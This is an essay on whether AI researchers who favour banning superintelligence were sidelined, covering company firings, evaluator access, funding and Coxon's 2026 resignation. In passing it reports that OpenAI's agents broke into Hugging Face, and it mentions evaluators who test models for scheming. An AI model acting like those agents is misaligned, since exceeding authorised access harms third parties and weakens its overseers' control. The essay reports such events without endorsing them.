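Other employees have opposed company policy and changed it. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, attributes their influence to the shortage of top researchers, some of whom have been offered pay worth hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees told Curi that they had also helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting it. The company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California.

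Six people told The New York Times that staff at AI companies were urging executives to pause development until it had proper safeguards. OpenAI announced the three dismissals about a week after its researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe endorsed the Sanders bill, and he was not among those dismissed. This is only weak evidence that the company was not looking for ban advocates to remove, because it covers one employee over about a week.

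The bargaining power Curi describes belongs mainly to scientists whom companies would struggle to replace. A programme manager such as Wang, or a junior researcher in her first job, has much less. Eminent scientists outside the companies are also well protected. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published a paper on the risks of automating AI research with Hinton and Bengio, who had both signed the demand to prohibit superintelligence. The lead author was Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank. The day after the paper came out, Chan told reporters that "we can't trust them completely" about the safety of the companies' models (Gioino, 2026). Neither signing the demand nor being known to distrust the companies had kept these researchers from working with senior company staff.

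### Publication review

Firing is rare, but publication review affects everyone who wants to publish research at a company. A former OpenAI employee, who spoke to Transformer anonymously because he feared professional retaliation, remembered an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. He said most comments from outside the research team were about optics, and few were about whether the work was sound. People began to avoid projects they expected the company to block. A former OpenAI researcher also told Transformer that claims about how good AI will be faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides.

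These accounts are about unwelcome findings, and neither source described OpenAI holding back a paper because its author wanted a ban. The tightening began around 2022, when companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI started to commercialise their work, so it can't have been a response to the pause letter. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, recalled feeling fairly well insulated from commercial pressure, so researchers' experience evidently varied with their team and the year.

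Review could still weaken the case for a ban without anyone at the company intending it. If an employee finds that a safeguard fails more often as models improve, a reviewer worried about headlines may ask her to soften the conclusion, and campaigners then lose evidence they would have used. An employee may also never start such a project, and then outsiders have nothing to notice.

A company can also discourage caution without rules. Employees at frontier developers told Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, that colleagues celebrate the people who build new systems more than those who urge caution. This probably affects promotion and status, for a careful engineer as much as for somebody who wants a ban. But these employees chose to speak, so their accounts don't show how common the attitude is.

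### What outside evaluators can see

Starting in the summer of 2026, some safety researchers outside the companies gained wider access to unreleased models and incident records. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that designs safeguards in case models work against their operators, use its offices for six days, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026).

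Anthropic began to keep Amodei's promise in October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, along with work by SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture. METR's six researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarised a TechCrunch report. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications. It can ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

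Anthropic has divided evaluators into three levels, and so far only METR is at the top. Evaluators in the middle can publish without the company's permission but see less than METR does. SecureBio, at the lowest level, needs permission to publish its results.

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information but can't object to a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless it establishes the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, though it may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed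 the choice of partners but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-like access Altman had promised.

METR's experience suggests that organisations don't automatically lose access when their findings are unwelcome. Its investigation had exposed the scale of the Hugging Face attack, and both companies gave it more access afterwards. However, turning METR away would have been awkward that autumn. Both companies had signed a voluntary agreement at the White House promising outside assessment, and California sued OpenAI in the week it announced its evaluators, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. Korbak, who had dealt with METR while at OpenAI, had already lost his job.

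The campaign groups are absent from all these arrangements:

| Group | Main work | Public position | Announced access, July to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Tests what models can do and investigates incidents | Does not campaign for a ban | Six staff inside Anthropic; two assessments planned at OpenAI; OpenAI incident data |
| Redwood Research | Designs safeguards against uncooperative models | Does not campaign for a ban | Six days at OpenAI's offices after the Hugging Face attack |
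| Apollo Research | Tests models for scheming | Does not campaign for a ban | Six staff inside OpenAI for four months |
| MIRI | Argues publicly for an international halt | Wants to stop the race to superintelligence | None |
| ControlAI | Lobbies legislators and drafts bills | Wants a ban on superintelligence | None |
| PauseAI | Organises protests | Wants a treaty to pause the most powerful systems | None |

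The table divides as neatly by occupation as it does by opinion. Apollo needs training records to do its job, while PauseAI would have little use for them. Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise in testing frontier models and must be independent of the company, for instance by holding no shares in it. A lobbying group would fail the first requirement whatever its views on superintelligence. MIRI, a former research organisation, is the nearest to an exception, but a company that gave it no access might be reacting to its opinions or to its lack of an evaluation team.

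The table also doesn't show which groups sought access, and a company can shut out only groups that want it. There is no public record of MIRI, ControlAI or PauseAI applying to either evaluator programme. A proper test would need an experienced evaluation group that openly supports a ban, and none of these six groups meets both conditions.

Companies could also influence evaluators without refusing anyone access. An evaluator that depends on access has a reason not to call for a ban on its hosts' main project, even if its staff privately favour one. It might also stay out of the argument because its staff disagree, or because readers trust a tester more when it isn't campaigning, and outsiders can't tell which reason applies.

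## Have funders and policy groups kept away from ban advocates?

Most safety researchers outside the companies depend on grants. Federal agencies have little interest in alignment research, according to Transformer, so non-profits turn to donors who are worried about AI. Donors' opinions of researchers are hard to observe, because a donor who has lost faith in a researcher can fund someone else without telling her, whereas a company has to tell her she is dismissed. Campaigners have their own theories about what donors think.

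### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving, which called itself Open Philanthropy until late 2025, recommends grants on behalf of several donors. The main one is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Transformer's figure of more than $205 million since January 2024 now looks far too low. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Transformer may have counted only published grants, since the newsletter *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* mentions that Coefficient Giving also makes grants it doesn't publish.

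Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, says the organisation directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, so roughly a third went to AI safety.

Other donors are growing quickly. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy givers, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that the total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June 2026. Still, Coefficient Giving has described itself and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy, and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. For example, it said it had been slow to act on its view that technical safety work was becoming more valuable. It has sometimes matched other people's gifts to help its grantees find more donors. Open Philanthropy told applicants for AI governance funding that the other philanthropists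 it advised each gave "far less" than it did, and usually liked only a narrow subset of its recommendations.

Researchers who depend heavily on one donor will try to guess what it likes, whether or not it has a view on a ban.

### What PauseAI US receives

Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US, the American branch of PauseAI, spent a decade in effective altruism, organising at Harvard and then working for the research group Rethink Priorities, before she left to campaign. Around the end of 2025, she wrote in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* that PauseAI US had an annual budget of $440,000 and three staff, and that she hoped to raise $1 million for 2026. Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments in 2025 were about 800 times PauseAI US's annual budget.

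The ratio proves less than it seems to, because research on large models costs more than visiting legislators and Elmore had never raised money before she started PauseAI US. Her figures also don't cover ControlAI or MIRI. When a commenter said her group had trouble raising money, she objected that it had many funders, including the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and was probably healthier than charities that depend on Open Philanthropy. The group has done a fair amount on its budget, and reports 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 5,000 calls and emails to them.

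Small donors in effective altruism have been friendlier than the institutions. In 2024, Effective Altruism Forum users voted on how to divide a donation fund, and PauseAI US ranked very well but narrowly missed a share. Some people who had read the discussion gave to it directly. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), a donor moved AI risk up his priorities and said he was most optimistic about advocacy for regulation to pause or slow AI development. He thought it disturbingly likely that alignment research would not succeed before superintelligence arrived. Elmore thinks that younger and less involved people on the forum tend to like the idea of a pause, and that the opposition comes from a core community in the San Francisco Bay Area.

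### Reasons given and reasons suspected

Elmore writes that in 2023 Open Philanthropy gave her "nonsensical reasons" for refusing to explore a pause as a policy or as something to campaign for. She now believes its staff lied to her and were serving Anthropic's interests. She experienced the refusal herself, but she inferred the motive and doesn't say what convinced her of it. She also doesn't repeat the reasons, so nobody else can judge whether they were nonsensical.

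Her suspicion has some basis, because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. But so was Jaan Tallinn, who led the company's first big funding round. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute and is the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and both have supported PauseAI US, so a stake in Anthropic evidently doesn't prevent a donor from funding a campaign against it.

Open Philanthropy's side comes mostly from Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on its AI governance grants and posts as lukeprog. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, he complained in late 2024 that people increasingly misunderstood what his organisation funded and why. He wrote that people could not tell from a rejection why a project had been turned down, and that most of the guesses he had heard were wrong. Often the organisation liked a project but thought another donor would suit it better, or had other priorities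 that quarter. Because it was so unsure which risks mattered most and what would reduce them, it had put most of its AI money into training people and basic research, and less into advocacy for particular measures. That policy would disadvantage PauseAI US even if everybody at Open Philanthropy admired Elmore. Many funders would make the same choice, since a failed campaign can make its cause harder to support, whereas a failed study just wastes money.

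Muehlhauser was not answering Elmore, and his account doesn't settle what happened in 2023. He did try to rebut the wider charge of loyalty to the companies by posting examples of Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees criticising them. The examples help his case a little, but asking the government to stop a company's work is a bigger step than criticising its safety record, and a funder could easily tolerate such critics while avoiding ban advocates.

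Muehlhauser, an influential grantmaker, doesn't seem to find talk of extinction embarrassing. Speaking for himself, he wrote that since 2010 his own reading of the arguments had been that if anyone built superintelligence under anything like current conditions, probably everyone would die or be severely disempowered, though he was less sure once he took other people's opinions into account. He thought people with stronger versions of this belief should argue it "loudly and repeatedly", because the main obstacle was a lack of political will. He also thought that people working behind the scenes for years had achieved most of the concrete progress. He shared much of the campaigners' fear, and his main doubt was how much public argument could achieve.

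Reputation and politics do affect some grants. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures didn't consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, though he said that other donors had millions available for it. A critic in the same discussion claimed that publicly criticising Good Ventures or Moskovitz could reduce an applicant's chances. Neither point is about a ban, but the campaign for one now includes allies of Steve Bannon, and Good Ventures might consider itself the wrong funder for a group that courts them, whatever it thinks of superintelligence.

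### Elmore and the effective altruists

Elmore says effective altruists dismiss a pause mostly because they fear damaging their reputation with AI companies and losing access to them. She also complains that they stayed away from her protests and then cited the small turnout as a reason to reject a pause.

Elmore described an earlier stage of this in early 2024, in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*. She was working on animal welfare when the pause letter came out. Some people in AI safety told her that of course they would pause if they could, but that it was impossible. Others reacted nastily, and she felt they were shaming her by suggesting that only an outsider could think a pause was a good idea. This is a first-hand account, but it comes from one person, who remembers these reactions as the start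 of a quarrel.

In the same interview, Elmore said the Institute would never have published the letter if it had "listened to what everybody was telling them in the community". If so, the first big call to stop went ahead against the advice of the people whose standing it might affect. But Elmore didn't work for the Institute, and she named nobody who had advised against the letter. The host of the interview, which was on the Institute's own podcast, moved on without confirming or disputing her claim. The claim is hearsay, though fairly plausible given the reactions she got herself.

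By late 2025 Elmore also wanted distance from effective altruism. She wrote that PauseAI is "not an EA organization" but a coalition of anyone who wants a pause, for any reason. She no longer thought effective altruists were worth the time it took to persuade them, and told them so ("You've lost the plot, you're tedious to deal with"). Several readers who sympathised with a pause, including one who had worked on a project with her organising director, replied that she was attacking people who agreed with her.

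Elmore's tone makes it harder to tell whether people were rejecting her policy or the way she argued for it. A commenter who reviewed her forum record found that her posts about AI had mostly scored well over the previous two years. One that told readers they were selling out and deluded ended at +3 after 60 votes, which suggests a lot of both support and anger. The commenter thought sharply worded posts usually lose points there, whatever the merits of the argument, but that tone couldn't explain all the negative votes on her comments. Some readers probably voted against the policy itself. A researcher who made the same case politely might have lost less, but might also have attracted fewer of the disillusioned people who, according to another commenter, find Elmore's bluntness refreshing.

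### Disavowals by policy groups

The clearest public break involved John Sherman, a television producer who became a campaigner after reading Yudkowsky's article in TIME. The Center for AI Safety hired him as its director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) reports that podcast clips had surfaced in which he said people should respond to the AI race by burning down the laboratories. The Center said such statements didn't reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the laboratories down.

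The Center rejected talk of arson, as almost any employer would, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, had stood by the pause letter in 2023. The episode is therefore weak evidence that policy groups shun people for wanting AI development to stop. It does show how quickly one person's remarks can become a problem for an organisation that hires from the campaign.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, published *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025. He urged funders to dissociate themselves "very clearly" from attempts to build a popular movement, and told policy organisations not to use the publicity from protests or from Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He worries that, because most people know little about AI safety, a protest that goes wrong may be the first thing they learn about it, and that opponents can use it against everyone in the field. He accepts the research showing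 that radicals can help moderates, but says the benefit depends on the public seeing them as clearly separate, which is unlikely if the same donors pay for both.

Leicht says senior officials in the Trump administration already watch where AI safety money comes from, and readily dismiss much of the advice they can trace to the field's major funders. This would hurt a moderate think tank as much as a protest group, since officials can trace a grant whether or not its recipient wants a ban. It would also mean that some of the stigma in Washington comes from association with the donors.

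The field had not kept as far from the campaigners as Leicht's advice implies it should, and he wrote because he saw the two drawing closer. MATS, the training programme for early-career researchers, had begun to steer some of them towards building a movement, and PauseAI's campaigns were gaining support from other safety organisations. The same small circle of donors funds MATS and much of the research, so some of their money may already reach movement-building indirectly. In April 2026 Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, published the opposite argument to Leicht's, that the field needs a broad public base. If Coefficient Giving has a position on popular campaigning, it hasn't imposed it on Transformer.

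### Threats and attacks

In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after the authorities and its own security staff warned of a threat purportedly made by an activist. Early reports described the activist as a senior member of Stop AI. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025), written while details were still emerging, reports that both Stop AI and PauseAI issued statements condemning violence. PauseAI also forbids its members to break the law.

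PauseAI had reason to speak up, because people confuse it with Stop AI. Elmore says she expelled Stop AI's founders from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law and stage disruptive stunts, and that they then basically stole PauseAI's name. Under the same post, a reader blamed PauseAI after protesters interrupted a talk by the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism and called him a murderer, but withdrew the accusation when a friend pointed out that the protesters were from Stop AI. If people on the Effective Altruism Forum mix up the two groups, officials and reporters who follow the subject less closely probably do too.

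In a more serious attack, in the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in, and reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. According to Transformer, he had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over the previous couple of years, and had written online about existential risk. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Within 48 hours police arrested two more people for shooting at the house, then released them pending investigation. Neither had any reported connection with the first man.

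People who worked on AI were quick to condemn the petrol bomb, while many social media users outside the field cheered it. That split makes it harder to apply the usual fear that radicals discredit moderates. Safety researchers might have lost standing with frightened executives but not with members of the public who already disliked those executives.

Nobody seems to have studied whether these incidents changed how companies, funders or officials treated researchers who don't campaign. Events in the following months suggest that the incidents didn't cause a general retreat. OpenAI let METR and Redwood into its offices after the Hugging Face attack that summer, and Coefficient Giving committed slightly more to AI safety in August 2026 than in all of 2025. However, demand for safety research after the attack could easily have hidden any damage from April. Neither fact rules out smaller losses,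 such as an executive who stopped meeting outside researchers.

### Campaigners who reject company researchers

Some campaigners keep their distance from researchers paid by AI companies. Felix de Simone, an organising director at PauseAI US who used to work on environmental policy, told Transformer that some people in AI safety still see certain companies as "good guys", although all the companies are in the same race. He said the climate movement learned decades ago not to trust industry. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore calls working at an AI laboratory "evil" and says technical safety work will become meaningful only after a pause, with real regulators outside the companies. A supporter in the comments called it immoral that 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, still advertises safety jobs at Anthropic and OpenAI.

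Elmore's attitude appears to have hardened since early 2024, when she said on the podcast that many of the company safety staff she knew were more positive about pausing than she had expected. At the time, she objected to the rewards, such as high pay and being treated as heroes, that made it easy for them to rationalise the work. She still says anyone who comes to support a pause will be welcome in PauseAI.

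An alignment researcher at Anthropic who privately favours a ban would risk her employer's trust by saying so, and could expect some ban advocates to condemn her job anyway. But campaigners differ on whether to condemn people who work at AI companies. In March 2026 Elmore and Soares spoke at a protest that began outside Anthropic's office. One of its demands was that chief executives promise to pause if everyone else did, which a company employee could support without resigning. Sanders accepted endorsements of his bill from people who still worked for the companies.

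## Did the calls let privately worried researchers speak?

By September 2026, employees of frontier developers were writing under their own names that AI might kill everyone. If the calls to stop made that possible, the benefit to the field could outweigh a good deal of lost respect elsewhere. Crediting the calls would require evidence that researchers were worried but silent before March 2023, and that the calls did more to change this than the alarming behaviour of AI systems.

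### Worry and silence before the pause letter

The best evidence of early worry comes from surveys, which don't publish respondents' names with their answers. In 2022, before ChatGPT, AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The typical answer was 5%, rising to 10% when the question mentioned humans losing control of advanced AI (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). The first survey, in 2016, had produced the same 5% for "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. These conference authors gave their answers in years when, by Krueger's account, most academics dismissed the subject.

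This gap between survey answers and public talk could come from researchers hiding their worries in public, but it could also come from indifference. Few of these researchers had thought much about smarter-than-human machines, and someone who writes 5% only because the form asks for a number isn't hiding a worry.

By 2022, people who worked on alignment were complaining online that machine learning researchers who came to worry about advanced AI seldom told their colleagues. They thought these researchers kept quiet because the subject sounded too much like science fiction, because colleagues might hear a warning as an attack on their field, and because scientists had no accepted way of asking whether some research should be done at all. Some concluded that worried people should be as blunt as possible, to show others that such things could be said. Someone with experience at a large technology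 company said instead that engineers were too absorbed in making models work to think about the distant future. These accounts can't show how many researchers were silently worried and how many were too busy to think about the subject, since both groups look the same from outside.

### Hinton, Bengio and the letter

Hinton is the most famous person to have voiced private worries about AI in 2023. Working at Google had constrained him, but his worries were fairly new. When he left that May, he told The New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but had changed his mind. He hadn't wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public while he worked there, and he later explained that he had left so he could discuss the dangers without considering how this would affect Google.

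He didn't credit the pause letter in his explanations that spring. He said he hadn't signed it because people in China would carry on if Americans stopped. The letter may still have helped him by showing, a month earlier, that newspapers would take the subject seriously, but this is a guess.

The letter mattered more to Bengio, who had signed it to alert the public. In a blog post that August, he described how hard it is for researchers to accept that their life's work could do great harm. This obstacle differs from fear of colleagues, because researchers who can't bring themselves to believe in a risk have no private opinion to conceal. Seeing other people's signatures is unlikely to be enough to change their minds.

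The clearest claim that the letter freed people to speak came from Tegmark, whose institute published it. He told The Guardian in September 2023 that he had sensed a lot of pent-up anxiety about AI, which people were afraid to express for fear of sounding like scaremongering Luddites, and that he had wanted the letter to make such worries socially safe to share. He thought it had more impact than he had expected, but as an organiser he was likely to think so. He was also talking about people around the world, most of whom had no colleagues in machine learning they might offend. His account fits Bengio reasonably well and Hinton poorly. Nobody has asked the hundreds of less famous researchers whom it may fit best.

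Within the companies, the extinction statement of May 2023 was probably more useful to worried researchers than the pause letter. Once the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed it, an employee who said that AI might cause extinction was expressing a concern her chief executive had publicly endorsed. Warnings from well-known people may also have helped outside the companies. In a summary of a podcast interview, Qureshi writes that technical AI safety seems better insulated than other parts of the AI world from "low-status perceptions", thanks partly to pioneers such as Hinton raising the alarm. But neither Hinton's warnings in 2023 nor the extinction statement asked for a halt, so any protection they gave did not come from a campaign for a ban or pause.

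### What company employees feared

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had dropped exit agreements that threatened former staff with the loss of their shares if they criticised the company. The anonymous signers had already decided to speak out but feared retaliation, so better contracts would help them more than a pause letter would.

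Connor Leahy, the US director of ControlAI, described another fear to The New York Times, in the article that The Irish Times reprinted. He said there had long been a "shroud of not speaking too publicly" because people were scared of being seen as "too alarmist, too extreme", but that there was now "a bit of a dam break".

Leahy's organisation campaigns for a ban, so he benefits from the claim that experts who were afraid to speak now say publicly what he has been saying. But people outside his campaign report something similar. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose resignation set off the events Leahy was discussing, wrote that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear privately, according to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026). The employees who spoke to Palisade Research also described a culture that gave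 little credit for caution.

A ban campaign could ease researchers' fear of seeming extreme or make it worse. An engineer who admitted in 2024 that she was frightened would have been associated with Bengio and Hinton, but also with Yudkowsky, who had written that governments should be willing to destroy rogue data centers by airstrike. Leahy's remark explains why people kept quiet, but it isn't evidence that campaigns like his led them to speak up.

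### The employees' letter of July 2026

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do. Nine people told The New York Times about these discussions, and many participants agreed that companies were building AI too fast.

Late that month, employees of the frontier developers published the petition *Pacing the Frontier*. Jasmine Wang signed it, either before or after OpenAI dismissed her. Nolan puts the number of signatories at more than 1,300, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. That is about a hundred times as many as signed the June 2024 letter, but the comparison exaggerates how much bolder employees had become, because the 2024 letter accused companies of silencing their staff, while the 2026 petition asked for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development,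 which an executive could accept without stopping anything.

The petition may still have made later warnings easier. An employee who read the list of signers could see that more than a thousand colleagues shared at least part of her worry. In the threshold model, the list would have added many insider voices at once. By September, some employees were joking that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed.

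### Coxon's resignation

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR in late August, and later wrote that companies were racing to build machines much smarter than any human and that "we may not survive this". His departure attracted far less attention than that of Coxon, his former teammate at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which developers train it on enormous amounts of text, images and code. He had joined OpenAI in 2023 and had been at Anthropic for about four months. On 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned because neither company was acting responsibly. He wrote that the people building AI think it might wipe out humanity within the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped what was at stake, while those at Anthropic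 had, but believed they must win the race because nobody else would behave responsibly. His thread drew more than 170 million views, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*.

Private messages at Anthropic support Coxon's claim that his colleagues already thought this way. One employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying," adding that it was just "public-facing now". Another wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public" and called this a good thing. A dozen employees at several companies told The New York Times about similar conversations in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners. This is the strongest evidence in the story that researchers said more among themselves than in public. But it comes from a few messages and a dozen people in 2026, so it can't show how many felt this way before the pause letter.

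What these researchers had kept private also matters. Business Today's *'Strong chance that we could all die'* reported that Anthropic answered Coxon by saying it had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks", and the company has warned of catastrophe for years. Coxon went further, saying that the danger was close and that his employer was making it worse. He told WIRED that colleagues at Anthropic used the phrase "crunch time" for the next year or two, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Employees can repeat their company's general warning without risk, but it is harder for them to say that the company has no adequate answer to it.

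Evan Hubinger, who leads one of Anthropic's safety teams, wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. Both were still working at Anthropic when they wrote this. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) describes Hubinger, Marks and Coxon as three researchers who went public on the same night.

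Researchers had resigned with warnings before, and Lichtenberg (2026) asked why Coxon's case drew so much more attention in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Nolan stressed that current employees had backed Coxon. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* compared him to someone who lit a match to a pile of worrying developments that had not separately caught the world's attention. Both explanations are plausible, and neither depends on a campaign for a ban.

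### People who spoke after him

Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) says Coxon's warning prompted "a slew of others" at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI to speak. Mikita Balesni posted his estimate on 10 September. The Straits Times reported that Wang responded to Coxon's resignation by writing that it was "hard to overstate how dangerous" the race towards recursive self-improvement was. On 11 September, Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was "worried that AI will kill us all". Julie Steele asked for a slowdown the same week.

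Hubinger, Marks, Balesni and Kirsch all spoke before Amodei published his essay on pacing on 12 September, so they didn't wait for a chief executive to make the subject safe to discuss. The sequence looks like the threshold model, with each person who spoke prompting the next within hours or days.

However, some of these people had already been speaking publicly. Hubinger co-wrote a well-known 2019 paper on how a trained system could pursue goals its makers did not give it. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wrote that rapid progress could lead to an irreversible loss of control in the very near term and that most people could die. He had published similar estimates before, and in April 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover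 at 22%. In September 2026 both men reached a far larger audience with a view they had long held, or a somewhat more urgent version of it.

Other researchers may have changed their minds. Roy Bahat, who runs the investment firm Bloomberg Beta, said that sober researchers who prided themselves on being even-handed were "now sounding terrified". If they became terrified only that summer, they had not been hiding their fear before then. Preference falsification better explains the unnamed employees in the group chats, who by their own account had been saying the same things for some time. Nobody knows whether any of them later spoke in public.

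### Whether campaigners prompted Coxon

Coxon had long known the ideas behind the ban campaign. He read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, and after university he joined the London branch of the rationalist community, which grew up largely around Yudkowsky's writing. But the calls to stop don't seem to have moved him much. He joined OpenAI in the year of the pause letter. A friend tried to talk him out of working on pretraining, arguing that it was dangerous for the world, but he stayed. A former colleague called him a "normal researcher" who wasn't known for being vocal about safety. Coxon says he assumed governments would coordinate a slowdown if one became necessary.

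He has given several reasons for changing course. He noticed when people left OpenAI's safety team, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who later forecast how AI might develop. He also saw the models improve at mathematics much faster than he expected. In an interview the day after his announcement, he said that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face had made him more afraid that companies could not keep control. He described the decision as "mostly a gradual emotional thing" until "it kind of snapped". In the published accounts, neither he nor anyone who followed him names a call for a ban or a pause as the reason for speaking.

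People dispute when campaigners became involved. Coxon says he first decided on his own just to leave, then sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community. Researchers at non-profits that have long warned of catastrophe quickly amplified his posts. He told The Washington Post that he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread the posts, but had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement beforehand.

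Pirate Wires, which covers Silicon Valley, then reported that the communications firm DEY. Ideas + Influence had been working with Coxon. Pirate Wires had obtained an email from 9 September in which the firm tried to book him for an interview, and two people with direct knowledge confirmed the arrangement. That same day, Coxon had told Fox News that he had worked with no third parties. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) reports that the firm represents Yudkowsky, works with MIRI, and had booked interviews for Soares to run alongside Coxon's. RedState is a conservative site hostile to regulation, and its article treats the denial as a lie.

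The email casts doubt on what Coxon told Fox News, but it is dated the day after his thread appeared, so it doesn't show that the firm or MIRI had anything to do with his decision to resign or to publish. The firm's clients have also included Timnit Gebru, one of the pause letter's fiercest critics, so hiring it is weak evidence of anyone's opinion on a ban. MIRI's president clearly benefited from the attention, and he may have been ready for it. The available evidence suggests that the campaigners helped Coxon reach a bigger audience after he had decided to leave.

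That help also made Coxon easier to attack. According to Hindustan Times, AI enthusiasts described his exit as part of a coordinated plot to win regulations that favoured the biggest companies. They would probably have said something similar about any critic, but the booking email let them present the accusation as news and gave people with no opinion about extinction a reason to question his honesty.

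### Ridicule

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, mocked Coxon, writing that asking him about extinction was "like asking your AC guy about climate change". Delangue was attacking Coxon's standing directly, by denying that his expertise covered the subject. The comparison has some force, because Coxon had trained large models but had not worked on safety, and he had about three years' experience of AI research. But he had also heard what senior people at two leading developers said in private, and an air-conditioning engineer has no equivalent source of information. Hugging Face had been the victim in July, and Delangue later offered to help with Amodei's proposals, so he evidently thought some of the danger was real.

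Several people at a Goldman Sachs conference told the BBC that Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said there that Coxon's comments were untrue. According to another account, Huang admired Coxon's courage but questioned his claims about the future and called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. The Pentagon rejected the extinction warning, and China dismissed the American executives' concerns as "fearmongering".

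None of these critics was a machine learning academic judging a colleague. Huang sells chips that a slowdown would leave idle, and the Pentagon and the Chinese government had strategic reasons to object. Their scorn shows that by September 2026 a researcher could still expect ridicule for talking about extinction, but it shows little about whether fellow researchers thought less of him. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, even though Coxon had accused his company of gambling with people's lives.

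### What came first

The order of events makes it hard to give ban advocates much credit for what happened in September:

| Date in 2026 | Event | What people asked for |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI discloses the attack on Hugging Face; staff at three companies discuss it | No public demand |
| Late July | Employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* | Tools to slow automated AI development |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns; Hubinger and Marks back him | A coordinated slowdown |
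| 12 September | Amodei calls for pacing | Slower progress without a halt |
| 23 September | Sanders files his bill; two company employees endorse it | A ban on superintelligence and a pause until a new department has rules |

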